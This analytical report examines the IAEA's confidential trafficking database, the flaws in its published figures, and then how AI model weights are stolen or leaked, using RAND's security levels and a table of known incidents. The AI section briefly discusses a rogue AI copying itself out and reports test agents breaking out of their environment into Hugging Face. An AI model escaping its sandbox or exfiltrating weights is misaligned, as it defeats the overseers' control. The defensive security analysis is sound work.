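Sending ITDB reports to the Department of Safeguards may discourage the governments whose reports would be most informative. If a government's accounts conceal an older loss, a new report might lead inspectors to look again at the laboratory's past figures. The government could restrict Part 2, but inspectors would still see the type of material, the date and the place. Governments with honest accounts have little to fear, because they have to explain any missing uranium to Safeguards anyway.

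The State that files a report is often not the State that lost the material. When police seize enriched uranium, their government can file a report without another country's consent, even if it raises questions about that country's records of its nuclear material. This helps inspectors, but countries with recognized nuclear arsenals do not have to place all their material under safeguards. The GAO listed one of them, Russia, as the source in most of the early cases involving high enriched uranium or plutonium.

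The Incident and Emergency Centre, which coordinates the IAEA's response to radiological emergencies, also receives the reports. This is easier to accept because the Centre deals with injuries and contamination and does not judge whether a government has been honest. Whoever designs a channel for stolen model weights will similarly have to decide whether regulators may read the reports.

### Passing reports on at home

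Most people who could act on a report have no login. They depend on the point of contact, who can forward reports through internal channels or give one of the State's five accounts to another agency.

The IAEA suggests that regulators receive every report. Police and security services would always receive reports of incidents in Groups I and II, which have a likely or possible link to trafficking, and of thefts in Group III. Customs officers are mainly interested in material that has crossed a border or might do so. Licence holders and scrapyards would receive reports of thefts, losses and missing material, especially where the equipment resembles their own.

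Canada uses two distribution lists. The larger consists mostly of police, intelligence and border contacts, who receive only Groups I and II. People on the smaller list receive all three groups and review every incident for lessons and good practices. Most police officers have little use for a report about contaminated scrap in another country, and they might stop reading if they received dozens. But a regulator may learn more from a misrouted package than from a smuggling case, because the same courier or labelling error could cause problems in its own country.

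The suggested model conflicts with the rule that only officials should receive ITDB data, because most licence holders and scrapyards are private companies. A point of contact can avoid this conflict by passing on a warning instead of the report. A radiography firm, for example, only needs to know that thieves have been stealing vans parked outside hotels, so the warning can leave out the country.

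### Britain's eight incidents

The consent rule covers other States' data, so each government is free to publish its own. In September 2026 Pashby reported that the British Home Office had supplied a table of eight incidents when asked for the country's submissions since 2015. The incidents included the Litvinenko poisoning and a 2021 case in which fluorine-18, an isotope used in medical scans, was lost and then found. Pashby could not establish whether all eight had been public before.

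Britain was already publishing a good deal about incidents of this kind. Jones and Harvey (2014), in *Radiological Consequences Resulting from Accidents and Incidents*, describe 16 accidents and incidents involving the transport of radioactive material, in a review for 2012 that Public Health England sold for £15. In 2023 ONR, the nuclear regulator, released a table of thefts and losses during transport over four financial years:

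- in 2018/19, the theft of a box of radioactive medicines, which nobody recovered, and the theft of some industrial material that the thieves later dumped
- in 2019/20, none
- in 2020/21, the theft of a sample bottle containing weak natural radioactivity, and an attempt to steal a parked vehicle that its alarm prevented
- in 2021/22, three attempted thefts of vehicles carrying radioactive packages, and two lost packages that turned up again

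That makes nine transport incidents in four years. The Home Office listed eight incidents of all kinds over about a decade, and one of those, the Litvinenko poisoning, was not a transport incident, so at most seven could match ONR's nine. If the Home Office's list is complete and each line covers one incident, at least two of ONR's incidents were never reported to the IAEA.

There may be an innocent explanation. Transport rules typically exempt material as weakly radioactive as the sample bottle, and ONR did not believe that the people who tried to steal the three vehicles in 2021/22 were after the packages. But the ITDB accepts attempted thefts and naturally radioactive material, so the Home Office would have been using its discretion if it left these incidents out. It may also not have been told about them, since ONR does not itself report to the database.

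Britain seems to have told its public about thefts that it did not report to the IAEA, so fear of exposure can hardly be why it didn't report them.

### For and against secrecy

The main argument for keeping reports from the public is that governments would otherwise report less. According to Power Technology, the IAEA's position is that confidentiality and security maintain trust in the whole exercise. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it by running the same database publicly for comparison. The growth in membership fits the argument, but most members reported nothing in 2025, and Georgia did not report promptly in 2006 despite the promise of secrecy. The British figures suggest that for routine thefts, secrecy matters less than whether the regulator and the point of contact talk to each other. Secrecy probably matters much more when a government has lost enriched uranium from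 one of its own laboratories, and those are the reports other countries most need.

Protecting investigations is a stronger reason to keep reports confidential. Police who have arrested a seller may still be looking for the supplier, who could learn from a published summary what the police know. A thief could also learn from publicity that the heavy box in a stolen van is valuable. Details of how thieves got past a lock may help other thieves. The authorities can warn people in danger without opening the database. The need to protect an investigation declines with time, though, and is small once the trial is over.

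Confidentiality prevents anyone outside the participating governments and the IAEA from checking the record. The IAEA's public figures are accurate as far as anyone can tell, but they often lack details a reader would want. When the IAEA (2025) announced the figures for 2024, it said that three incidents were likely related to trafficking or malicious use, but a reader cannot look up the three cases. In its factsheet for 2013, the IAEA mentioned seizures of weapons-usable material in which the seized amount appeared to be a sample from a larger, unsecured stock. It did not name the countries or say whether anyone had found the rest. It also expressed concern that high enriched uranium kept appearing in scrap metal, without saying where. Nuclear Engineering International relates that the totals jumped in 2006 and 2007 because one State changed its reporting practices, but does not name the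 State.

Power Technology acknowledges that grouping incidents by motive is subjective, but says there is "little arguing with the data" the ITDB has collected. For outsiders this is true mainly because they lack the information to dispute it. They cannot tell whether a government had good evidence for putting a theft in Group III, or whether it failed to report a theft.

Other participating governments are better placed to notice an omission, and the secretariat can ask questions. But a government that spots one may prefer not to embarrass a partner, or may have learned of the incident from intelligence it doesn't want to reveal. Outside researchers brought the missing uranium at Sukhumi to public attention, and they also count incidents reported in the press as a partial check on the official count. Secrecy also limits the secretariat's staff, who can correct an exaggerated media story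 only as far as the State concerned allows.

The case for secrecy is strong for a recent Part 2 and much weaker for the country, year and type of an incident ten years ago. Publishing those three facts would reveal no police source and would let researchers compare the official record with court cases and press reports. In 2026, ONR received a request for British data in roughly this form, by year and without specific locations or the names of reporting organisations.

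Some governments would object to a published list by country, because it would show which countries had reported losing the most material. A country that reported carefully would look worse than one that reported nothing. The IAEA could not publish such a list unless each State agreed to release its data. Until a State agrees, anyone who wants its record has to ask its government.

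## What the pooled figures show and what they miss

The IAEA published its latest factsheet on 23 March 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, by the end of 2025, the ITDB held records of 4,626 incidents dating back to 1993. Of these, 359 are in Group I (confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use), 1,120 in Group II (intent undetermined) and 3,147 in Group III (not linked, or unlikely to be linked, to trafficking or malicious use).

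The published totals don't show what share of incidents involved trafficking. Group I, nearly 8% of the total, could be too high an estimate because it includes scams in which nobody had any radioactive material. It could also be too low, because Group II includes every theft whose motive the police never learned, and some of those thieves presumably meant to sell what they took. If all of Group II were trafficking, the share would be 32%. It is probably much closer to 8%, since most people who steal a van want the vehicle rather than any radioactive material inside it.

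### Sources, scrap and amateur sellers

Most incidents do not involve weapons material. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 14% involved nuclear material and 60% other radioactive material, while the remaining 26% mostly involved contaminated items such as scrap. Most of the missing items were radioactive sources from industry, hospitals or laboratories. According to the IAEA's 2019 factsheet, the industrial sources came mainly from weld inspection and similar testing, construction and mining, and most contained iridium-192, caesium-137 or americium-241.

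The IAEA describes most trafficking incidents as opportunistic, with improvised plans, little money and poor technical knowledge. When it knows the motive, it is usually profit. A few cases in the past decade were better organized and involved people who had trafficked before or had committed other crimes. Nearly 4% of the reported thefts, or about 29, had a confirmed link to trafficking. The IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded and finds it hard to describe an illicit market. These findings come from sellers whom police caught, so a competent seller might never appear in the data.

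Group III consists mostly of unauthorized disposals, unauthorized shipments and discoveries, and all three categories include cases involving scrap metal. When a furnace melts a radioactive source such as cobalt-60 along with scrap, the contaminated metal can end up in household goods. In 2024 governments reported more contaminated manufactured goods than before, such as used pipes. When the IAEA announced the increase, Elena Buglova, who directs its Division of Nuclear Security, interpreted it as a sign both that some countries struggle to prevent unauthorized disposal and that the detectors work. Both are probably true, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

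In 2026 the IAEA put the most emphasis on thefts during transport. Governments have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. Almost 55% of them happened during authorized transport, and over the past decade the share is nearly 70%. That is about 12 reported transport thefts a year, out of an estimated 20 million shipments. Very few shipments are stolen from, but a source is evidently easier to steal from a parked van than from a locked store.

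### The 400 unrecovered thefts

Many outlets repeated a figure from the same announcement, that the material was still missing in more than 59% of the transport thefts, or "about 400 incidents". Environment Africa Magazine's *Global atomic energy agency IAEA reveals about 55 of 4626 nuclear* (2026) made a stronger claim above its story, that "over 400 incidents of stolen nuclear materials" were unresolved.

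The arithmetic is wrong. About 400 of the 730 thefts (55%) happened during transport, and in about 237 of those (59%) nobody has reported recovering the material. Most likely someone at the IAEA meant "about 400 incidents" to describe all the transport thefts and put the phrase next to the wrong figure. The magazine's version also wrongly calls the stolen items nuclear material, when most were industrial or medical sources and few can have been nuclear material. Physics Today avoided the miscount by reporting only that more than half of the transport thefts remain unresolved.

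Even the figure of 237 needs careful reading. The IAEA ranks sealed sources from Category 1, which can kill within minutes if unshielded, to Category 5, the least dangerous. It says authorities recover most stolen or lost sources in Categories 1 to 3 because they search hard for them. For most incidents in Categories 4 and 5, no follow-up report confirms a recovery. Some of those sources are surely still missing, but police may have found others without anyone updating the incident report. The total of 730 also includes failed thefts, which leave nothing to recover.

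Other IAEA figures on recovery differ. IAEA Bulletin's *Nuclear Security* (2020) reported over 250 thefts of radioactive sources in ten years, with around one third unrecovered. That figure covers thefts from any location, while the 59% covers only transport thefts since 1993. Either the locations or the time spans could explain the gap. According to JAEA, 18 of the 20 thefts in 2024 involved Category 4 and 5 sources. Ten of those 18 were still missing, but the authorities had recovered the other two sources, which were more dangerous.

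Someone worried about a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material, would want to know how many stolen Category 1 to 3 sources are still missing. That number is probably small, but it would be far more useful than 237 or 400.

### How to read a trend

The yearly totals look like a simple series. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives the 2019 total, and Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* cites IAEA documents for 2020 and 2021. The IAEA announced the next two totals (IAEA 2023, 2024).

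| Year | Incidents reported | States that reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 189 | 34 of 134 | IAEA |
| 2018 | 253 | 49 of 138 | IAEA |
| 2019 | 189 | 36 | Power Technology |
| 2020 | 111 | not given | Meyer |
| 2021 | 120 | not given | Meyer |
| 2022 | 146 | not given | IAEA |
| 2023 | 168 | 31 of 145 | IAEA |
| 2024 | 147 | 32 of 145 | IAEA |
| 2025 | 236 | 34 of 145 | Nuclear Engineering International |

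The yearly total appears to count incidents added to the database that year, whenever they happened. The database held 4,390 incidents at the end of 2024 and 4,626 a year later, a difference that exactly matches the 2025 total of 236. Late reports could therefore raise the total substantially, so it doesn't show on its own that 2025 was a bad year.

The group totals hint at which incidents were reported late. JAEA gives the totals at the end of 2024 as 353 for Group I, 1,065 for Group II and 2,972 for Group III, so 2025 added 6, 55 and 175 incidents respectively. Group II, which includes most thefts, had gained only 22 in 2024. The ten-year share of thefts that happened in transport also rose from about 65% to nearly 70% in a single year, which is unusually fast for a ten-year average. One or more governments probably sent in a backlog of transport thefts, in which case part of the year's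 headline finding about transport comes from the backlog too.

The IAEA used to count incidents differently. Its *Trafficking in Nuclear and Radioactive Material in 2005* reported 103 incidents for that year and separately listed 57 that had happened earlier, mainly in 2004. The method behind the 2025 figure would have given a total of 160 for 2005.

The factsheets' charts cause the opposite mistake, because they place incidents in the year they happened. Reports for the most recent years are still arriving, so the last bars are always too short. In 2013 the IAEA warned that reports ran two to three years behind and that the figures for 2010 to 2012 would probably rise. In 2019 it gave a similar warning about 2017 and 2018. A decline in the last two or three years of such a chart is therefore unreliable until the next few editions have come out.

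A single government can also distort the whole series. The number of incidents had risen steadily since 1993, then jumped in 2006 and 2007 and later settled at around 180 a year. The jump looked like a worldwide surge in lost and stolen material, but it came from one State changing its reporting practice.

Better detection has a similar effect. Reports of disposals, shipments and discoveries increased between 2003 and 2005, while countries were installing radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards, and then levelled off at 100 to 140 a year. Contaminated scrap was presumably already crossing those borders before the detectors were installed.

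The regrouping that took effect in 2016 broke the older series. At the end of 2012 the IAEA listed 419 incidents of unauthorized possession and related crimes, 615 thefts or losses, 1,244 other unauthorized activities and 69 that it could not place. These add up to more than the 2,331 incidents then in the database because a theft followed by an attempted sale counted in two groups. Four years later the IAEA put 270 incidents in the new Group I. The drop from 419 to 270 doesn't show that trafficking fell, because both figures are running totals, which can only fall if the definitions change. The IAEA warns readers not to compare the new figures with those from before 2017.

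In the new series, Group I grew by 68 between the end of 2018 and the end of 2024. The figures for 2019, 2023 and 2024 were 6, 6 and 3, which leaves 53 for 2020 to 2022, when governments reported 377 incidents of all kinds. If all 53 were new cases, trafficking was several times more common in those years than before or after. It seems likelier that governments updated older reports and moved thefts from Group II to Group I as investigations ended.

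The IAEA also reports a long-term decline in incidents involving nuclear material. Their share of all recorded incidents has fallen, from about 30% of just over 650 at the end of 2004 to 14% of 4,626 now. But the number of nuclear-material incidents recorded has risen from about 195 to about 650. That is an average of 16 a year up to 2004 and about 21 a year since, although some of the later reports concern earlier events. If the yearly number has fallen, it must have fallen from a peak after 2004. Much of the drop in the share comes from growth in other kinds of incidents, especially those involving contaminated scrap.

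### Counting the dangerous cases

High enriched uranium and plutonium matter most, and the published counts of these cases have changed several times.

| Incidents up to the end of | How the IAEA described them | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trafficking in high enriched uranium and plutonium | 18 |
| 2005 | Trafficking in high enriched uranium and plutonium | 16 |
| 2012 | Unauthorized possession of high enriched uranium or plutonium | 16 |
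| 2016, 2017 and 2018 | Group I | 12 of high enriched uranium, 2 of plutonium, 4 of plutonium-beryllium sources |

The count fell by two, to 16, between 2004 and 2005, although the description stayed the same, and the IAEA gave no reason. It may have reclassified two incidents or merged duplicates. The count then stayed at 16 until 2012, even though Georgia reported its seizure of 79.5 grams during that period. If the IAEA included that case, as one would expect, at least one older case must have dropped out of the count.

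The regrouping probably explains the next change, from 16 to 14 cases of uranium and plutonium. Group II has 3 incidents of high enriched uranium and 1 of plutonium, and some of these may have counted as unauthorized possession under the old scheme. Adding the plutonium-beryllium sources, small devices that emit neutrons, brings the Group I total to 18. The 2004 count was also 18, but nothing in the factsheets indicates that it included such sources, so the match may be a coincidence. The Group I numbers have been stable since the regrouping, including in IAEA (2018).

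Group III contained 16 high enriched uranium incidents at the end of 2016 and 18 two years later, more than Group I. Two incidents from 2005 show how minor these can be. In New Jersey, somebody accidentally threw away a package containing 3.3 grams, and a Japanese nuclear power station lost a detector containing 0.0017 grams. The IAEA saw little terrorist risk in either but thought they exposed weak security at places that handle the material. Scrapyards have also received shipments contaminated with enriched uranium, most recently in 2014. The three groups together contained 33 high enriched uranium incidents by the end of 2018, but only 12 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use.

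The IAEA's statement that the last seizure of a kilogram or more of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994 appears to leave out a 1995 case. *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (Zaitseva and Hand, 2003) describes a worker who carried 1.7 kilograms of uranium out of the Elektrostal fuel plant near Moscow that year. Russian security services arrested a businessman who tried to sell it. The uranium was enriched to 21%, just above the threshold for high enriched uranium. The IAEA may exclude the case because the material would make a poor weapon, or Russia may not have reported the material as weapons-usable.

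### The States that reported nothing

In 2025, 111 of the 145 participating States reported nothing. The highest number of reporting States in the table is 49, in 2018, just over a third of the members. A State may report nothing because it had no incidents, failed to detect them, or chose not to report them.

Some States that report nothing in a given year surely had nothing to report. A country that loses one source every five years and reports every loss would appear in the annual count only one year in five. More than 34 States must have reported at least once in a decade.

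Other countries miss incidents because they lack equipment. A State without detectors at its scrapyards, for example, will find few contaminated shipments. Detection is limited even where equipment exists. Zaitseva and Hand explain that a customs officer cannot easily check whether the contents of a shielded container match the declaration, and that sending a sample to a laboratory costs money and delays the cargo. Some Russian officers had been reprimanded for ordering tests that found nothing, and were reluctant to order more.

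The strongest evidence that the ITDB misses incidents governments know about comes from Russia. Rostpotrebnadzor, the Russian agency for consumer protection and public health, counted 209 cases associated with loss of control over radiation sources in 2018 and 192 in 2019, according to published agency documents that Meyer found. The ITDB received 189 reports from the whole world in 2019. The Russian total includes events that don't belong in the ITDB, such as travellers who set off a border detector. But if only half of the 2019 cases did belong, they would equal about half of the world's reports that year. Either Russia sends the IAEA a small part of what its own agencies record, or it sends the reports years late.

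### What journalists and regulators publish

Outsiders could best check the ITDB against a database that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research centre, kept for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organization. CNS collected incidents from January 2013 onwards, using official notices and news reports, and anyone could download the database. For the 2020–2021 edition, its researchers searched in eleven languages. They recorded at least a date and a place for each incident and, where they could, the material, the type of device and whether anyone had found it. CNS stopped updating the database in February 2023.

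For years the two databases produced similar totals. CNS recorded 1,558 incidents from 2013 to 2021, about 173 a year, close to the ITDB's long-term average. But for 2020 and 2021, CNS found 352 incidents while the IAEA had 231.

The earlier agreement was partly luck, because the two databases covered different sets of countries. *CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* (Cotton, Mauger and colleagues, 2017) recorded 143 incidents in 19 countries for 2016, while the ITDB received 189 reports from 34 States that year. Even allowing for late reports, governments were evidently telling the IAEA about incidents that had not appeared in the press or public notices. CNS depended on the few countries that routinely publish incidents. The United States, Canada, France, Belgium, Japan and South Korea supplied 86% of its 2016 cases, and the United States alone supplied 64%.

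This makes the United States a useful test. CNS recorded 150 incidents there in 2021, while the IAEA counted 120 worldwide. As in Britain, fear of exposure cannot be the reason for the gap. Some reports may have reached the IAEA in later years, and the United States may not have bothered to report trivial incidents. Cotton and colleagues point to emergency exit signs that glow with tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The United States reports large numbers of missing signs, while other countries that presumably use them do not. A total can therefore miss unreported thefts and still overstate the danger because it includes lost signs.

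CNS acknowledged biases in its own data. Ukraine's security service publishes trafficking cases but not ordinary losses, so the CNS record for Ukraine overstates the share of incidents that were criminal. For Russia, CNS had only media reports, which yielded 50 incidents in nine years, while Rostpotrebnadzor counted 401 in two. Belgium had one to three incidents every year from 2013 to 2019 and then none in 2020 or 2021, while Japan went from a steady few to two and then none. CNS asked both regulators why and received no answer. Readers of the ITDB face the same uncertainty about 111 States and cannot see which ones.

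The CNS data on recovery are also weak because researchers did not routinely go back to old entries, so a source found two years after its loss stayed on the list as missing. The IAEA's form at least allows updates, though governments have to submit them.

Deciding what counts as one incident is also difficult. Between 2009 and 2015, two joint projects by Ukraine and the United States collected 14,755 old radioactive sources from bankrupt companies. Ukraine announced the total without details, so CNS could not enter the sources in its database. If each source counted as one incident, they would add up to three times as many incidents as governments have reported to the ITDB since 1993.

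The two databases agree on the main point about ordinary thefts. Where CNS knew the circumstances, more than twice as many of the 170 thefts between 2013 and 2016 happened in transit as at a fixed site. In almost 90%, nobody was attending the source. Many of these are probably the same American thefts that the United States reported to the IAEA, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The CNS entries add detail that the factsheets lack. In one case near San Juan, Puerto Rico, police found a stolen truck within a day, but the gauge it had been carrying was gone. A tracking device on the gauge, rather than only on the truck, might have helped police recover it.

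### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Lyudmila Zaitseva and Friedrich Steinhausler looked more closely at the most serious thefts in an older database, the Database on Nuclear Smuggling, Theft and Orphan Radiation Sources, which they set up at Stanford University. It added unconfirmed reports from the press and other open sources to the official list of cases that governments had confirmed. This made it less reliable because, as Zaitseva and Steinhausler warned, journalists often confuse weapons-usable material with other radioactive material and get enrichment levels wrong.

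By about 2004, Zaitseva and Steinhausler's database contained 25 cases of trafficking in weapons-usable material that they considered highly credible. Governments had confirmed 17 of these to the IAEA but had not reported the other eight, even though state officials had publicly acknowledged them. Zaitseva and Steinhausler did not know why. So about a third of the best-documented cases in the most serious category were missing from the official record at the time. Some may have been added since, as Georgia's 2006 case was after newspapers published it.

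The data leave out cases nobody documented, so they fit both possibilities the two researchers raised: either trafficking in weapons-usable material is rare, or professionals carry it out so discreetly that it largely goes undetected.

Much of the evidence for undetected thefts comes from thefts that police solved. Using the same database, Zaitseva and Hand examined seven known thefts or attempted diversions of weapons-usable material, six of them by insiders. In all but one case, the thieves got the material out unnoticed. Police caught them weeks or months later, when their attempts to sell it attracted attention.

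Inventories missed these thefts because employees took small amounts at a time. In the 1992 Luch case, Russian police recovered 1.5 kilograms of uranium that a technician named Leonid Smirnov had taken 25 to 30 grams at a time, too little to show in the plant's accounts. Police arrested him by chance at a railway station. At a plant in Glazov, employees each month stole an amount equal to a small part of the loss that the accounting rules allowed. Managers did not discover that about 300 kilograms of low enriched uranium was missing until security agents had seized part of it. At Elektrostal, the radiation detectors at the exit were out of order when the uranium in the shopping bag went past.

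The thieves who got caught were also bad at selling. A butcher in St Petersburg offered samples of stolen uranium at weekly markets, and six men in Vilnius took their caesium to a physics institute to ask what it was worth. A thief who already had a buyer would not need to do either. Some smugglers of less dangerous material were much better at selling. Managers and staff in the closed nuclear city of Lesnoy illegally exported valuable non-radioactive isotopes for three years before police broke up the ring, and a group at the Mayak plant shipped radioactive iridium to Britain on false customs papers for about two years.

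The case for rarity rests on weaker evidence but is still reasonable. Zaitseva and Steinhausler found no apparent links to organized crime in any of the 25 cases, and no hard evidence that the buyer was a state or terrorist group. Most of the thefts took place when Russian nuclear workers were going unpaid for months, and that crisis has passed. A successful trade lasting three decades would probably have left some trace, such as a police case or a defector's account, even if no weapon was ever built. Still, a discreet buyer who only wanted to store the material would leave very little trace.

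Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events two lists have both missed from how much the lists overlap. If the lists are independent and nearly every entry on one is also on the other, few events are missing from both. Outsiders cannot use this method here because the Stanford database took in the official cases, so the lists are not independent, and because the IAEA keeps the ITDB's entries confidential, so outsiders cannot match them with the CNS entries. A participating government could try it for its own incidents. Outsiders can say only that the published count of weapons-usable cases is a minimum and that, in the early 1990s at least, the operators who had lost the material were usually the last to find out.

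### Uses of the analysis

The transport finding has the clearest link to policy. When the IAEA published guidance on securing radioactive material in transport, Heather Looney, the head of the section responsible, cited the database to explain why the guidance mattered. Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material* quotes her as saying that more than half of all reported thefts happened during transport. Nuclear News noted that in 2026 the IAEA released its factsheet on the opening day of an international conference on transport in Vienna. In both cases the figures supported a priority the agency already had, and neither case shows that the data shaped the content of the guidance.

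The enriched uranium found in scrap metal is a better example, because a pattern in the reports led to an investigation. The reports began in 2009 and continued into 2012. By 2013, investigators had examined the uranium's nature and origin, and the IAEA was working with national authorities and expert institutions to learn more. The IAEA's 2017 and 2019 factsheets still described the repeated finds, the latest in 2014, as a concern. They gave no result from the investigation, though the participating States may know more.

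The IAEA also uses the database as a reason to bring officials together. In 2018 it held five meetings on trafficking in the participants' regions and ways to share information, attended by 160 people from 102 States. Twice as many States took part as reported an incident that year.

It is harder to establish whether any government has changed a rule because of the ITDB's analysis. The biennial study, the product most likely to prompt a change, goes only to participants. By contrast, CNS could use its public entries to propose a legal duty to report losses of Category 1 and 2 sources and a ban on leaving Category 1 to 3 sources unattended in vehicles.

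The published figures also don't show whether the transport guidance has worked. Transport's share of thefts has risen since Looney spoke, but it would also rise if licence holders had secured their buildings and thefts there had fallen. To find out, one would need yearly counts of transport thefts by date of incident, and enough time for late reports to come in.

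## How AI model weights are stolen or leaked, and how anyone would know

The ITDB's forms are designed for radioactive material, a physical thing that people can see is missing, find and return. Model weights are a file, so whether a similar channel could handle them depends on how they are stolen or leaked and who would notice.

### What a thief gets

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights until the model gives useful answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines the finished weights as billions of numbers that represent the model's knowledge. To run the model, a user also needs the architecture, a much shorter description of how a computer should combine those numbers.

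A model's weights attract thieves because the weights are the product of the data, research and computing that make a model expensive to build, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense but still needs the architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

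A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers normally reach a model over the internet, so its developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone with his own copy can alter the weights until the model stops refusing.

The file is small for something so expensive. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A line that carries one gigabit (one billion bits) per second would move those eight trillion bits in about two hours and 13 minutes. Developers can often store each parameter in half a byte with little loss of quality, which halves the time.

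RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but a terabyte of weights has to be copied out over a network or onto a device. It therefore recommends limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit (one million bits) per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months instead of two hours. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic for this reason. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would obstruct legitimate work without stopping thieves.

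### How weights leave a developer's control

RAND listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach model weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other targets. Most of the methods fall into a few broad categories.

Outsiders can break in by stealing an employee's login or exploiting a software flaw. Insiders can copy weights they have access to through their jobs, for money, under threat or because a foreign intelligence service placed them there. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

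Partners hold weights too. A cloud company may run the model on its own machines, and some customers receive a copy to run on theirs. The developer then depends on the partner's security and staff.

Some exposures need no skilled attacker. An administrator may leave a storage system open to the internet or forget an old copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Many people are looking for such mistakes. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most visitors were probing for usable models or trying stolen passwords for them. They wanted to run someone else's model at the owner's expense, which is theft of access rather than of the weights.

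An AI system could also copy weights, including its own, without being told to. *Securing AI from exfiltration* (multipliercg) lists a rogue system that copies itself out and spreads among the dangers that weight security should prevent. No case of this is publicly known, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. The agents reached the internet through a previously undiscovered flaw, according to OpenAI (2026).

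### Security levels

RAND's report is the source of the vocabulary that developers and governments now use for weight security. It defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
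| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the few operations they rank highest |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. According to Multipliercg, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the level into a standard that companies could adopt.

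Outsiders have little information about developers' security levels. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that companies do not publish this. The estimate is consistent with testimony from Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an American think tank. He told a hearing that the United States could not protect its weights if China's ruling party decided to steal them, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

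Legislators have had to ask companies for basic facts about the security of their model weights. In April 2026, senators asked nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whether they could prevent Chinese theft of their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). One question asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Five months later, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked five companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights. Two rounds of letters in one year suggest that Congress had no regular source for this information.

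### The public record

The known cases are few, and most of them involved secrets other than weights.

| When | What got out, or may have | Weights? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google documents on AI chips and data centres | No | Google's investigation of an employee |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI staff discussions | No | Newspaper report in July 2024 |
| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA models | Yes | The files spread online |
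| January 2024 | A model from the French company Mistral | Yes | The files appeared online and Mistral confirmed the leak |
| March 2026 | Source code from Anthropic | No | Anthropic exposed it by accident |
| July 2026 | Data at Hugging Face | None reported | Hugging Face found the intrusion |
| October 2026 | Conversations at OpenAI | No | Criminal charges |
| Late 2026 | Supposed Anthropic weights | Claimed | Anonymous post |

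RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day, citing press reports on LLaMA and Mistral. Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both are leaks, in which someone with lawful access, or close to it, released the weights. Both are public because the person responsible wanted other people to have the files, whereas a spy or a competitor would have kept quiet.

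Confirmed cases of theft for secret use are harder to find. According to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on Khanna's letters, few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights. Few thefts may have happened, or few may have come to light. The same uncertainty applies to trafficking in weapons-usable uranium, though there are at least some arrests to study.

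A 2023 security breach at OpenAI stayed private for more than a year after the company told its staff and board. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had read employees' discussions of the company's technology on an internal forum, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI kept its models.

Prosecutions of insiders have so far concerned trade secrets other than model weights. In January 2026, according to the news site PixelMind AI, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage. The 2024 indictment described about a year of uploads to his personal account. Google found these uploads only by searching its old logs after a later upload drew attention to him.

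OpenAI's case is at an earlier stage. A former engineer is accused of hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in a room where executives met (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). A court filing mentions a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, not model weights.

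Companies have also exposed code and models by mistake. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes how Anthropic left nearly 2,000 source code files open for about three hours, and how some OpenAI customers briefly found unreleased models in a menu. The customers could use those models but not download them.

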